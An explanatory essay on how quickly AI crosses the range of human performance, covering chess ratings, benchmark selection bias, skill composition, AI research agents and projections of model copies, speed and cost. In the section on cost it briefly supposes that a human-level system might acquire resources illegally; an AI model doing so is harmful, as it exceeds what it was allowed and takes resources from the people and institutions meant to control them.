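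Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says AI took around ten years to reach expert level, but the dates she gives are again 20 years apart. The first program, in 1996, detected 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy patients. Eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program was already better than they were at finding the disease but worse at ruling it out. In 2016, a Google program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Neither program performed at a beginner's level, so this case covers only the top of the human range.

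AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where the human comparison is also narrow. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a person or program has to sort into categories, with five guesses for each. To set the untrained level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, mostly friends of the researchers, whose median error rate was 19%. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator who had practised. AI went from 15.3% errors to 4.5% in three years. But nobody trains for ImageNet from childhood as people do for chess, so we don't know how well a talented person could do.

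*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, puts the same progress at four years instead of three. It dates beginner level to 2013, when AI made about twice as many errors as people, and superhuman level to 2017, when it made half as many.

### Which skills the studies left out

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* also quotes the prompt that AI Impacts gave to researchers who wanted to study further cases. The prompt covers "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans", which leaves out skills where AI has passed beginner level but not yet the best people. Skills where AI progresses slowly are more likely to be left out. Suppose AI reached beginner level at two skills in 2000, and takes 10 years to surpass the best people at one and 50 years at the other. A 2020 study that followed the prompt would include only the faster one.

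AI is probably crossing the range of human ability slowly in driving. In 2017, Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been between the worst and the best human drivers for a while. He suggests that they were already superhuman at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, but worse than people at others, such as coping with ice or animals on the road. Their overall performance could then stay within the human range for years, because each part would cross that range at a different time.

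Other gaps in the selection of cases make AI's progress from beginner to better than the best people look slower than it usually is. A commenter on Alexander's essay noted that we hold contests between people and computers only where both have a chance. Computers didn't need decades to beat people at adding up a spreadsheet, so there was no long struggle to document. Grace names arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as cases where AI took years rather than decades.

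Games also attract people who practise for most of their lives, which raises the top of the human range. The poker history in *AI Performance on Human Tasks* is consistent with this. A program for one variety of Texas hold 'em played better than average in 1997, and another became unbeatable 18 years later, in 2015. The selection therefore biases the durations in both directions, so an average of the six would not predict how long AI will take to cross the human range in medicine or law.

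### Why steady progress can look sudden

If chess programs improved gradually for half a century, why did their victory seem so abrupt? The Elo formula gives part of the answer. It treats a player with rating *A* as having a strength of 10^(*A*/400), so 400 extra points make someone ten times as strong. A player's expected score in a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½, is that player's share of the combined strength of the two. Against an opponent with rating *B*, this is

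*E* = 10^(*A*/400) / (10^(*A*/400) + 10^(*B*/400)),

which simplifies to

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Suppose a program gains 50 points every year and always plays the same opponent, who never improves.

| Time | Program's lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years before they are equal | −800 | 1% |
| 8 years before | −400 | 9% |
| 2 years before | −100 | 36% |
| Equal | 0 | 50% |
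| 2 years after | +100 | 64% |
| 8 years after | +400 | 91% |
| 16 years after | +800 | 99% |

The program goes from scoring 9% against the champion to scoring 91% in 16 years. But it takes about 42 years to gain the 2,082 rating points between a beginner's 800 and the best human rating of 2882. For the first 34 of those years, the champion would take more than 90% of the points in their games, so the program would seem to be no threat, even though it was improving as fast as when it later overtook the champion. Real chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average between 1957 and 2006.

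Matches exaggerate the effect because a small advantage can produce a clear winner. If there were no draws, the program would have a 17% chance of winning an 11-game match two years before it equalled the champion, and an 83% chance two years after. Someone who read only the results of championship matches could easily conclude that the program had improved suddenly.

AI does sometimes improve suddenly, though. Alexander accepts that AlphaGo was a big jump after years of gradual progress in Go. The October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points under the Elo formula. Chess programs took eight years to gain that much. Games between two versions of a program may overstate how much the new one has improved against people, but even half that lead would be far more than chess programs gained in five months.

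General AI might also improve faster than chess programs did. Grace notes that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 points each time its hardware doubles. She estimates very roughly, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that a human brain would gain about 300 points if it doubled in size. Without better software, crossing the human range in chess would take 35 to 69 doublings of hardware at the chess programs' rate, but only seven at 300 points per doubling. She calls the correlations behind the estimate problematic, and says it is an open question whether AI could scale like a brain.

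### Tests that AI masters within months

Recent scores have risen much faster than chess ratings did. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 72.9% in February 2026, passing the human average of 60%, and later reached 95.0%.

Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and no model got credit for a faulty problem, 5% on the old set would equal about 9% on the sound problems. The corrections therefore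 explain little of the rise.

Neither result shows that AI crossed the whole human range in about a year. A test with equally hard questions works like a fixed opponent in chess. A system's score rises from 9% to 91% as it gains 800 rating points, which is less than two-fifths of the distance between a beginner and the best human player. A test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions would cover more of the range, but test designers often choose questions from a narrow part of it.

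They also tend to choose questions that AI can't yet answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that this biases comparisons with people, and that individual benchmarks are saturating (scores are becoming too high to show further progress) faster and faster. If a designer throws out every question that current models get right, those models will score close to zero on the test, however capable they are. A rapid rise from that score measures progress since the test appeared rather than since AI was a beginner.

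Charts can add to the confusion. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets the first AI score on each test at −100 and human performance at zero. If the first system was already better than most beginners, a line that climbs from −100 to zero in two years covers only the last part of the progress from no ability to human level, even though it looks like all of it.

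The human average on ARC-AGI-2, 60%, also doesn't show how well the best people do. An AI that scores above it has overtaken the average test taker but not necessarily the best one. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* reports that crowd workers averaged 77% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1, while a panel of people together reached 98%. If many people score close to 100% on a test, it can't show how far AI exceeds them.

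FrontierMath has the opposite problem, because most people would score close to zero. The Policy Lab reports that teams totalling 40 mathematics students and subject experts together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems, with four and a half hours and internet access. This baseline is for FrontierMath in general rather than Tier 4. So the rise from 5% to 97.6% probably took place near or beyond the top of the human range, and it doesn't measure how long AI took to get there from the level of a schoolchild.

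The Policy Lab placed AI models and several groups of people on the same scale, using mostly technical and scientific tests. It estimated that AI passed the average person in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in May 2025. If the trend continues, AI will pass top performers around October 2027, less than five years after it passed the average person.

On the lab's scale, the average person scores 0.55, an expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above the average person. This is very different from Yudkowsky's drawing. AI can still cross a wide human range quickly if it improves fast enough.

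The estimate for top performers is fragile because the lab lists only two scores for them, one from a top player on a geography test and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab also removed eight of its 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average person came out above the experts. So the five-year figure is an estimate for technical tests on which people and AI find roughly the same questions hard.

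### Can AI learn from people and still overtake them?

One reason to expect progress to slow near human level is that language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. The better a model gets at this, the more its answers resemble what people would write. Its poems and legal advice should then approach the quality of good human work and level off, since it has no examples of anything better. Some researchers therefore think it is a mistake to assume that these models will keep improving at their early rate far past human level. Exceptional work is also rare, so a model has much less material for learning what made Einstein unusual than for learning what he had in common with everyone else.

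This limit applies to what a model learns from people, and it isn't strict. Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment only has to copy down the result, but a model predicting the next number in the report has to work out what the experiment would show. A model can also combine the knowledge of many people and avoid some of their individual mistakes. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

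When a program can check the result, reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of examples. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program marks them, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. People don't have to supply a solution, or even be able to find one. In Go, the program only has to check who won. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only from games against itself and was much stronger than the version that had beaten the best human player.

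OpenAI brought this method to wide attention in language models with o1 in 2024, and other developers adopted it. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have answers that a program can check, have since risen far above what a model would be expected to achieve by imitating typical mathematical writing. These scores are strong evidence against a general ceiling at human level, but they don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because developers also changed the models' size, training data and tools during the same period.

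The ceiling is more plausible for skills where no program can check the result, such as giving strategic advice or comforting a friend. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers. But the model then learns to give answers the raters prefer, and they may not recognise advice that is better than their own.

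## Does a system that has the separate skills also have their combination?

Grace defines human-level AI by a list of skills, each considered separately, but most work needs several of them at once. A lawyer drafting a contract has to understand the client's business, know the law, foresee disputes and write clearly. Researchers call using several skills together to do one task "composition". A system could be much better or much worse at drafting contracts than its scores on the four skills suggest, depending on how well it combines them.

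### Why the whole might be superhuman

One argument for expecting a system that matches humans at each skill to beat them at the combination is that people specialise. Large projects therefore need teams, and teams make mistakes when one member hands work to another. Suppose a project has five parts, each done by a different specialist who gets it right 99% of the time, and each of the four handovers goes well 95% of the time. The team then succeeds with probability 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 77%. A single system that equals the specialists at every part, without handovers, succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Even a system that gets each part right only 95% of the time, less often than any specialist, would match the team.

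Breadth of knowledge could add to this advantage. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and in any of those pairs a method from one field might solve a problem in the other. Someone who knows ten fields well can look for such links in 45 pairs. A hundred specialists, one in each field, can only find the links by talking to each other. A system that knew every field could notice links that no specialist would see.

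Strengths may also compensate for weaknesses. A model that is mediocre at designing software might still write good programs because it remembers more documentation and makes fewer careless errors than a person. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from 2025, discusses whether language models' enormous knowledge could make up for needing so many examples to learn something new. Its author is unsure, and suspects that the knowledge hides a weakness in dealing with unfamiliar problems.

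The 95% figure assumes that nothing goes wrong between the parts, but even a single system can make mistakes when carrying the result of one part into the next.

### Chains, substitution and search

How much a weak skill matters depends on how the task combines it with the others. The table compares a person who is good at five skills with a system that is excellent at four of them and poor at the fifth. The last row uses a separate example, in which the system gets ten tries at a problem and the person gets one.

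| How the task combines skills | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: all five steps must succeed | 50% (four steps at 99.9%, one at 50%) | 77% (five steps at 95%) |
| Substitution: the best skill can do the job alone | 99.9% | 95% |
| Search with a reliable checker: one correct try is enough | 97% (ten tries at 30%) | 80% (one try at 80%) |

In a chain the probabilities multiply, so the system scores 0.999⁴ × 0.5, or about 50%, and the person scores 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The system scores lower even though it is better at four of the five skills. Perfecting those four would add only 0.2 percentage points to its score, but raising the poor one from 50% to 78% would put it ahead of the person. The poor skill is a bottleneck, the weakest necessary step, which limits the result however strong the other steps are. Preparing a company's accounts is like this if nobody notices a mistake until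 the end, and so is moving a database to a new server.

One skill can sometimes substitute for another. A chess program can make up for crude judgement of each position by looking many more moves ahead than a person can. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes something similar in mathematics, where AI systems mostly seemed to solve FrontierMath problems by recalling an obscure theorem or grinding through a long calculation instead of finding an elegant argument. The test gives full marks either way. But a mathematician who wants to know why a result is true may learn little from the long calculation, so whether one skill can replace another depends on what the work is for.

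Search works well for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing a formal proof or a program that has thorough tests. If tries are independent and each succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But a model that always solves the same 30% of problems, and never the rest, still scores 30% after ten tries.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time up to 32 tries at puzzles about distributing letters among containers. The chance that at least one try was correct approached 100% on easy puzzles and was zero on the hardest.

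The checker has to be reliable too. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. If each try has a 30% chance of being correct, ten tries produce a correct submission 88% of the time, compared with 97% with a perfect checker. If each try succeeds only 1% of the time, about five out of six accepted answers are wrong. A slightly unreliable checker is therefore most harmful on the hardest problems, where people would most like to use search.

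Most real work mixes these patterns. With a reliable checker and up to four tries at its 50% step, the system completes that step 94% of the time and the whole chain 93% of the time, well above the person's 77%. The person might also do better with extra tries. A software company can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, but checking whether the program is what the customer wanted is much harder. So the same system might be superhuman at projects with a precise specification and worse than people at projects with a vague one.

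### Early tests of two-step questions

Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked models questions that combine two facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain celebrity was born. They also asked for each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts. For OpenAI's GPT-3 models it was about 40%, and it hardly shrank as the models got bigger, even though larger models knew more of the individual facts.

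A model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them unless it writes out the intermediate step. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained a model on invented facts in separate documents, for example who a person's spouse is and which city that spouse was born in. When asked directly where the person's spouse was born, the model did no better than guessing. It could answer when it first wrote down who the spouse was.

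Current models routinely write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so these results are weak evidence of how well they handle two-step questions now. Researchers have recently turned to whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have.

### Training the parts does not reliably train the whole

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills, each practised separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For one pair, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training often raised scores on the separate skills above 69%, but most combined scores rose by only a few points, and the combined score for this pair did not rise at all.

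Not all of these failures show a difficulty with composition. Training raised accuracy on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, only from 6% to 22%. A model that still gets most pattern problems wrong will struggle with problems that require both pattern matching and another skill. The polynomial problem may also require knowing that the method for whole numbers works for polynomials, which neither practice set teaches.

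He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used simpler tasks with steps that are easier to separate. One task starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and asks the model to insert a 4, delete the first item, insert a 5 and give the final list. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. The copy trained on single operations was hardly better than the untrained model at sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The copy trained on sequences was much better at sequences, and about as good as the other copy at single operations. Two models from other developers showed the same pattern.

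The difference was largest when a task split into branches and the model later had to merge their results. Every version of the model did the single steps almost perfectly. But as whole tasks got longer, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero. The copy trained on whole tasks did substantially better, but its accuracy also fell sharply.

### How a small error rate becomes a large one

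Suppose a model gets 1% of single operations wrong and has to do 20 in a row. If the mistakes fall at random, it gets the whole sequence right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. But suppose instead that it fails whenever it has just switched from inserting to deleting, and never otherwise. If these switches make up 1% of the single-operation test, the model's error rate on that test is still 1%. If they make up 10% of the steps in real sequences, it gets the whole sequence right with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

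He and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If *ε* is the model's error rate on single operations, then

probability of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × *ε*.

*C* is calculated by dividing the average number of times each situation comes up in a correctly done task by its share of the single-operation examples, then taking the largest result. If the examples contain the same mix of situations as real tasks, *C* is the number of steps, so the limit for the model with random mistakes is 20 × 1% = 20%, close to its actual failure rate of 18%. For the model that makes its mistakes after switching, that situation comes up twice in an average task and makes up 1% of the examples, so *C* is 2/0.01 = 200. The limit is then 200 × 1% = 200%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

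Merging several results may put a model in situations that never occur in the single-operation examples. The proof then gives no limit, even for a model that performs each operation perfectly on its own.

The same reasoning applies to people. A student who can do every exercise in each chapter may fail an exam that mixes chapters, because the chapter headings showed which method to use. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that when a language model has only the examples in its prompt to learn from, its success also depends heavily on recognising that a task is a combination and matching each skill to the right step.

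### Practice on some combinations helps with others

There are far too many combinations of skills for an AI system to practise each one separately. A hundred skills form 161,700 sets of three. But a model can learn from some combinations how to do others.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. If one operation doubles every letter and another reverses the string, then applying both to "ab" gives "bbaa". The model learned to combine operations through reinforcement learning on simple combinations, but not through reinforcement learning on single operations. It could then do combinations it had never practised, including longer ones. The ability also transferred to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data word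 by word had none of these effects.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found similar transfer in mathematics. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that trained on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second. It then tested both versions on chains of three problems, longer than any in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Training on pairs |
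|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

With ordinary training, the largest model did worse than the second largest, so size alone was no substitute for practice at combining.

Transfer to new combinations has limits. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their model could handle more numbers than in training and calculations of a new shape. It learned to split the work evenly between two smaller calculations before it learned long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained unreliable. He et al. likewise found only modest gains when a new task also required skills missing from training.

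### What a model needs before it can learn to combine

Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose a task has four steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task in 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of its attempts. In a batch of eight attempts, there is only a 6% chance of at least one success to learn from.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how severe this problem can be. On chains of four string operations, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, despite having twice as much training data as a model first trained on worked combinations. The second model reached about 40% after that initial training and about 50% after reinforcement learning. When the operations never changed the length of the string, the corresponding scores were 48% and 61%.

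A different kind of preparation mattered in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small model to recall facts from biographies they had written of fictional people, and to use new facts supplied with a question. The combined task needed both abilities. For instance, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, but give only the editor's name. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored as follows on the combined task.

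| Training on worked examples | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on the combined task did far better than the one trained on the skills separately when questions used familiar relations, but worse when they involved a relation that the training never covered, such as someone's adviser. This suggests that it had partly memorised the familiar chains. When Cheng and colleagues then gave both models reinforcement learning on the combined task, the model that had learned the skills separately improved a lot and the other barely improved. A model that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well.

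Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates a new skill in such cases. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards and working backwards. Each method suits one type of puzzle. After training on a random mix of the two, the model scored about 80%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to at least 95%, on harder puzzles, mostly because the model learned when to use each method. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none discovered the other. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning largely refines what a model can already do.

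Yuan and colleagues would call the ability to perform an unseen combination of skills a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues count handling longer chains as an improvement in an old one. The label matters little for judging whether AI is at human level. In both accounts, a model can have the separate skills and still fail to combine them, and more training on the right tasks can fix this.

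All these experiments used small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and puzzles with one correct answer. Developers train leading models on many tasks that already combine skills. So the experiments are good evidence that we can't infer how well a system combines skills from its scores on each one, but they don't show that today's best systems combine skills badly. We need tests of whole projects to find out whether they do.

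### Two research projects

A large project is more than a list of smaller ones. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a programmer points out that after finishing one piece of a program he understands the whole problem slightly better, and many such small insights may lead him to rethink his approach. If a separate AI agent did each piece and then lost its memory, nobody would have those insights.

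*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two whole research projects. Each project started from the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. For each original paper, one of its authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

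The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in their harness. Of the 11 researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one called the paper's main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

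The agents had several of the skills that make up research. The reviewers thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. The agents could also get criticism from a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. This copy found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

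So the agents could propose ideas, carry out experiments and get sound criticism, but they didn't use the criticism to choose better ideas. In terms of the earlier example, they stopped searching even though they had a checker and plenty of tries left. But the checker may have been less useful than it seems, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

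One could also reply that judgement is itself a skill, and that the agents lacked it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether to blame poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on one idea. If judgement counts as a skill, the agents didn't have all the separate skills, so their failure isn't evidence about whether having them all is enough to have the combination. But this kind of judgement is hard to test without giving someone a whole project, so a list of skills that includes it predicts little that the project itself wouldn't show.

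The result is hard to compare with human performance. The original authors worked for months, and no person tried to answer either question in six days, so there is no human baseline under the same conditions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. To check that the harness wasn't to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol found better data but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it before it began testing its best idea on a large scale.

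Agents can complete some whole projects. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app without help. Building an app mostly takes the engineering that the research agents did well, and a developer can see whether the app works. A research project also requires someone to decide what is worth finding out.

### Single pieces of work and whole jobs

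Two tests from autumn 2025 seem to show a similar gap in ordinary jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covered 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared single pieces of work, such as a legal brief, by AI and by people, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. The best agent matched the freelancer's work on only 2.5% of them.

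The difference could arise just because every piece of a project has to be good enough, even if the AI has no trouble combining the pieces. If a project consists of five pieces of work, and each has a 47.6% chance of being good enough, then all five are good enough only 2.4% of the time. An AI that was about as good as professionals at single pieces would then fail almost every project. A freelancer with the same chances would fail just as often, so people must either do better on each piece or notice and fix their mistakes before delivery.

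The two tests also used different AI systems, and the freelance projects included 3D models, animations and other media that language models handle less well than text. The scores illustrate how far apart results on pieces of work and whole projects can be, but both are over a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

### When faster coding doesn't mean more software

Bottlenecks can also limit how much AI helps people who work with it. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured this in software development, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

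A rough model shows how this could happen. Suppose the 180% and the 30% describe the same team, coding activity measures how fast it codes, and everything else it does takes as long as before. If coding used to take a share *s* of the work on each release, the time per release falls from 1 to (1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8. If the team releases 30% more software, this equals 1/1.3, so *s* is about 36%. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems that customers report. Even if coding took no time at all, this team could release only about 56% more software.

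The model probably overstates how much useful code AI adds, because 180% is the largest increase the economists found and more activity can just mean longer or messier programs. It also can't explain the downloads, which depend on whether anyone wants the extra software. An employer who looked only at coding activity would think AI had nearly tripled the team's output, but the company's customers might hardly notice a change.

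## How much do speed, copies and tools add, and should people get tools too?

Most skill tests compare the quality of an AI system's work with a person's, and usually ignore how fast the system works and how many copies of it could work at once. If a program translates as well as a human translator, such a test would score them equally, even though an agency could run a thousand copies of the program overnight.

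AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, lists several advantages that machines could eventually have over brains. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a digital computer than in a brain. Developers can copy a trained model like any other file, and the copies can share skills far more easily than people can. A computer can also store a million pages without losing a word, although a language model doesn't remember its training text that exactly. Software needs no rest, and it can access other programs directly, for example by querying a database without reading the result off a screen.

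### A projection for 2030

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the size of these advantages for a hypothetical language model of 2030. He projected that its developer could use it to do the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, and that its copies could together gain about 2,500 years of learning in a day.

Both figures depend on an estimate of how fast people think. Steinhardt uses 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A model that produces 500 tokens a minute, day and night, does one "human-year" of work in a year.

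Training a model takes vastly more computation than producing one token with it, so a developer with enough computation to train a model can also run many copies of it. Steinhardt estimates that the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 human-years. He then scales this up to 2030.

| Step | Calculation | Human-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 900 billion tokens ÷ 263 million a year | 3,400 |
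| 33,000 times as much training computation | × √33,000, or about 180 | 620,000 |
| GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget | × 4 | 2.5 million |
| Developers run short of text to train on | × 100/180 | 1.4 million |

The square root appears because developers get the best results by splitting extra computation between a larger model and more text. With 100 times the computation, they would make the model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. Each token would then take ten times as much computation to produce, so the computation used for training could produce ten times as many tokens as before.

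Steinhardt gives the final figure as 1.8 million, although his factors multiply to about 1.4 million. The difference is small compared with his range of 400,000 to 10 million. The factor of 33,000 is also uncertain, because it lies between two forecasts of training computation that differ about twentyfold.

He expects each copy to think five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. Doing as much in that time would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours, which is close to Germany's entire workforce.

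But finishing in 2.4 months would take more hardware than the rest of the projection provides. A copy that runs five times as fast uses computing power five times as quickly, so running fewer, faster copies doesn't finish the work sooner on the same hardware. Steinhardt assumes elsewhere that training takes up to 1.2 years. If it takes that long, doing 1.8 million years of work on the machines used for training would also take 1.2 years, and finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many machines.

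The learning figure follows from the number of copies. Machines that can do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt rounds this down to a million copies, which in one day would gain a million days of experience, or roughly 2,500 years. The copies would pool this experience by averaging the changes that each copy's experience makes to the model.

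### The projection at 2026 prices

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a human-year of 263 million tokens would cost about $13,000, and an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours about $3,000. All 1.8 million years would cost about $24 billion. Text that the model reads costs extra, but a developer running its own model wouldn't pay the list price.

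Extra speed seems to cost more than Steinhardt assumed. He describes a way of spreading a model over more chips that makes each copy *k*² times as fast but cuts the hardware's total output by a factor of *k*. Doubling the cost of each token should then quadruple the speed. OpenAI's fast mode provides up to twice the speed at twice the price. Prices don't have to follow costs, so this doesn't refute the method, but customers can't yet buy four times the speed for twice the price.

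The weakest input is the rate of human thought. The figure of 380 words a minute is based on the clipped fragments in which people think. Written out in full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute. At that rate, the 1.8 million years become about 160,000, and a working year of thought costs $33,000 instead of $3,000. That may still be less than an employee costs, but the model's thinking is worth little if its quality is poor.

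### Why a million copies are not a million times faster

Some work has to be done in order. Suppose a research project takes one person 1,000 days: 100 waiting for experiments, 300 on reasoning where each step depends on the last, and 600 on work that several people could share. A thousand copies, each thinking five times as fast as the person, still need 100 days for the experiments and 60 for the reasoning. They finish the rest in about three hours. The project takes about 160 days, which is only about six times as fast, although the copies can do 5,000 times as much thinking per day. A million copies would save only about three more hours.

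Learning has the same limitation. A million copies that each spend a day with customers collect a huge number of examples, but none of them has had a second day to try out what it learned on the first. Steinhardt's 2,500 years therefore give the copies a wide range of experience, but not the repeated practice that one learner would get over that time.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If the copies made their errors independently, a majority vote among a thousand of them would almost always be right. But if all the copies give the same answer on half of the questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time, voting can't help on that half, and the majority can be right on at most 90% of all the questions. A shared error can also do more damage than one person's error. A lawyer who misreads a new law gives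 bad advice to her own clients, while a model that misreads it may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks about it.

Steinhardt recognised some of these limits. He guessed that his model would work for only a few human-days before someone had to correct or restart it. At five times human speed, that would happen every several hours. If each of 1.8 million agents needed ten minutes of attention every five hours, 60,000 people would have to be supervising them at any given time.

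### Human level at what price?

AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what people do, however much it costs, from AI that can do it as cheaply as people can. The first matters for how people would react to human-level AI and for whether such a system might acquire resources illegally. The second matters for jobs and economic growth.

A system can do very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that come without instructions, and still be expensive. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best run cost $18,817. People who tried the games earned $115 per session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. A person who completed every game would earn about $17.78 per game, so the cost of Astra's run would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games. If the test contained 100 games, Astra would have cost over ten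 times as much per game as a person.

ARC Prize also calculates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity per session. That figure is interesting for comparing brains with chips, but employers have to pay people wages. When considering whether a model could replace workers, we should therefore compare the price of using it with the person's pay.

The price of an attempt can also be misleading, because some attempts fail and someone has to check the results. A task that takes a professional two hours at $50 an hour costs $100 to do by hand. If a model attempts it for $5 and the professional spends half an hour checking the result, which costs $25, each attempt costs $30. If half of the attempts succeed, each success costs $60 on average. If only a quarter succeed, each success costs $120, so using the model is more expensive than doing the task by hand, even though the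 model's attempt costs only $5.

Some work has no price per completed task yet, such as the research papers by AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

### The slow chess program

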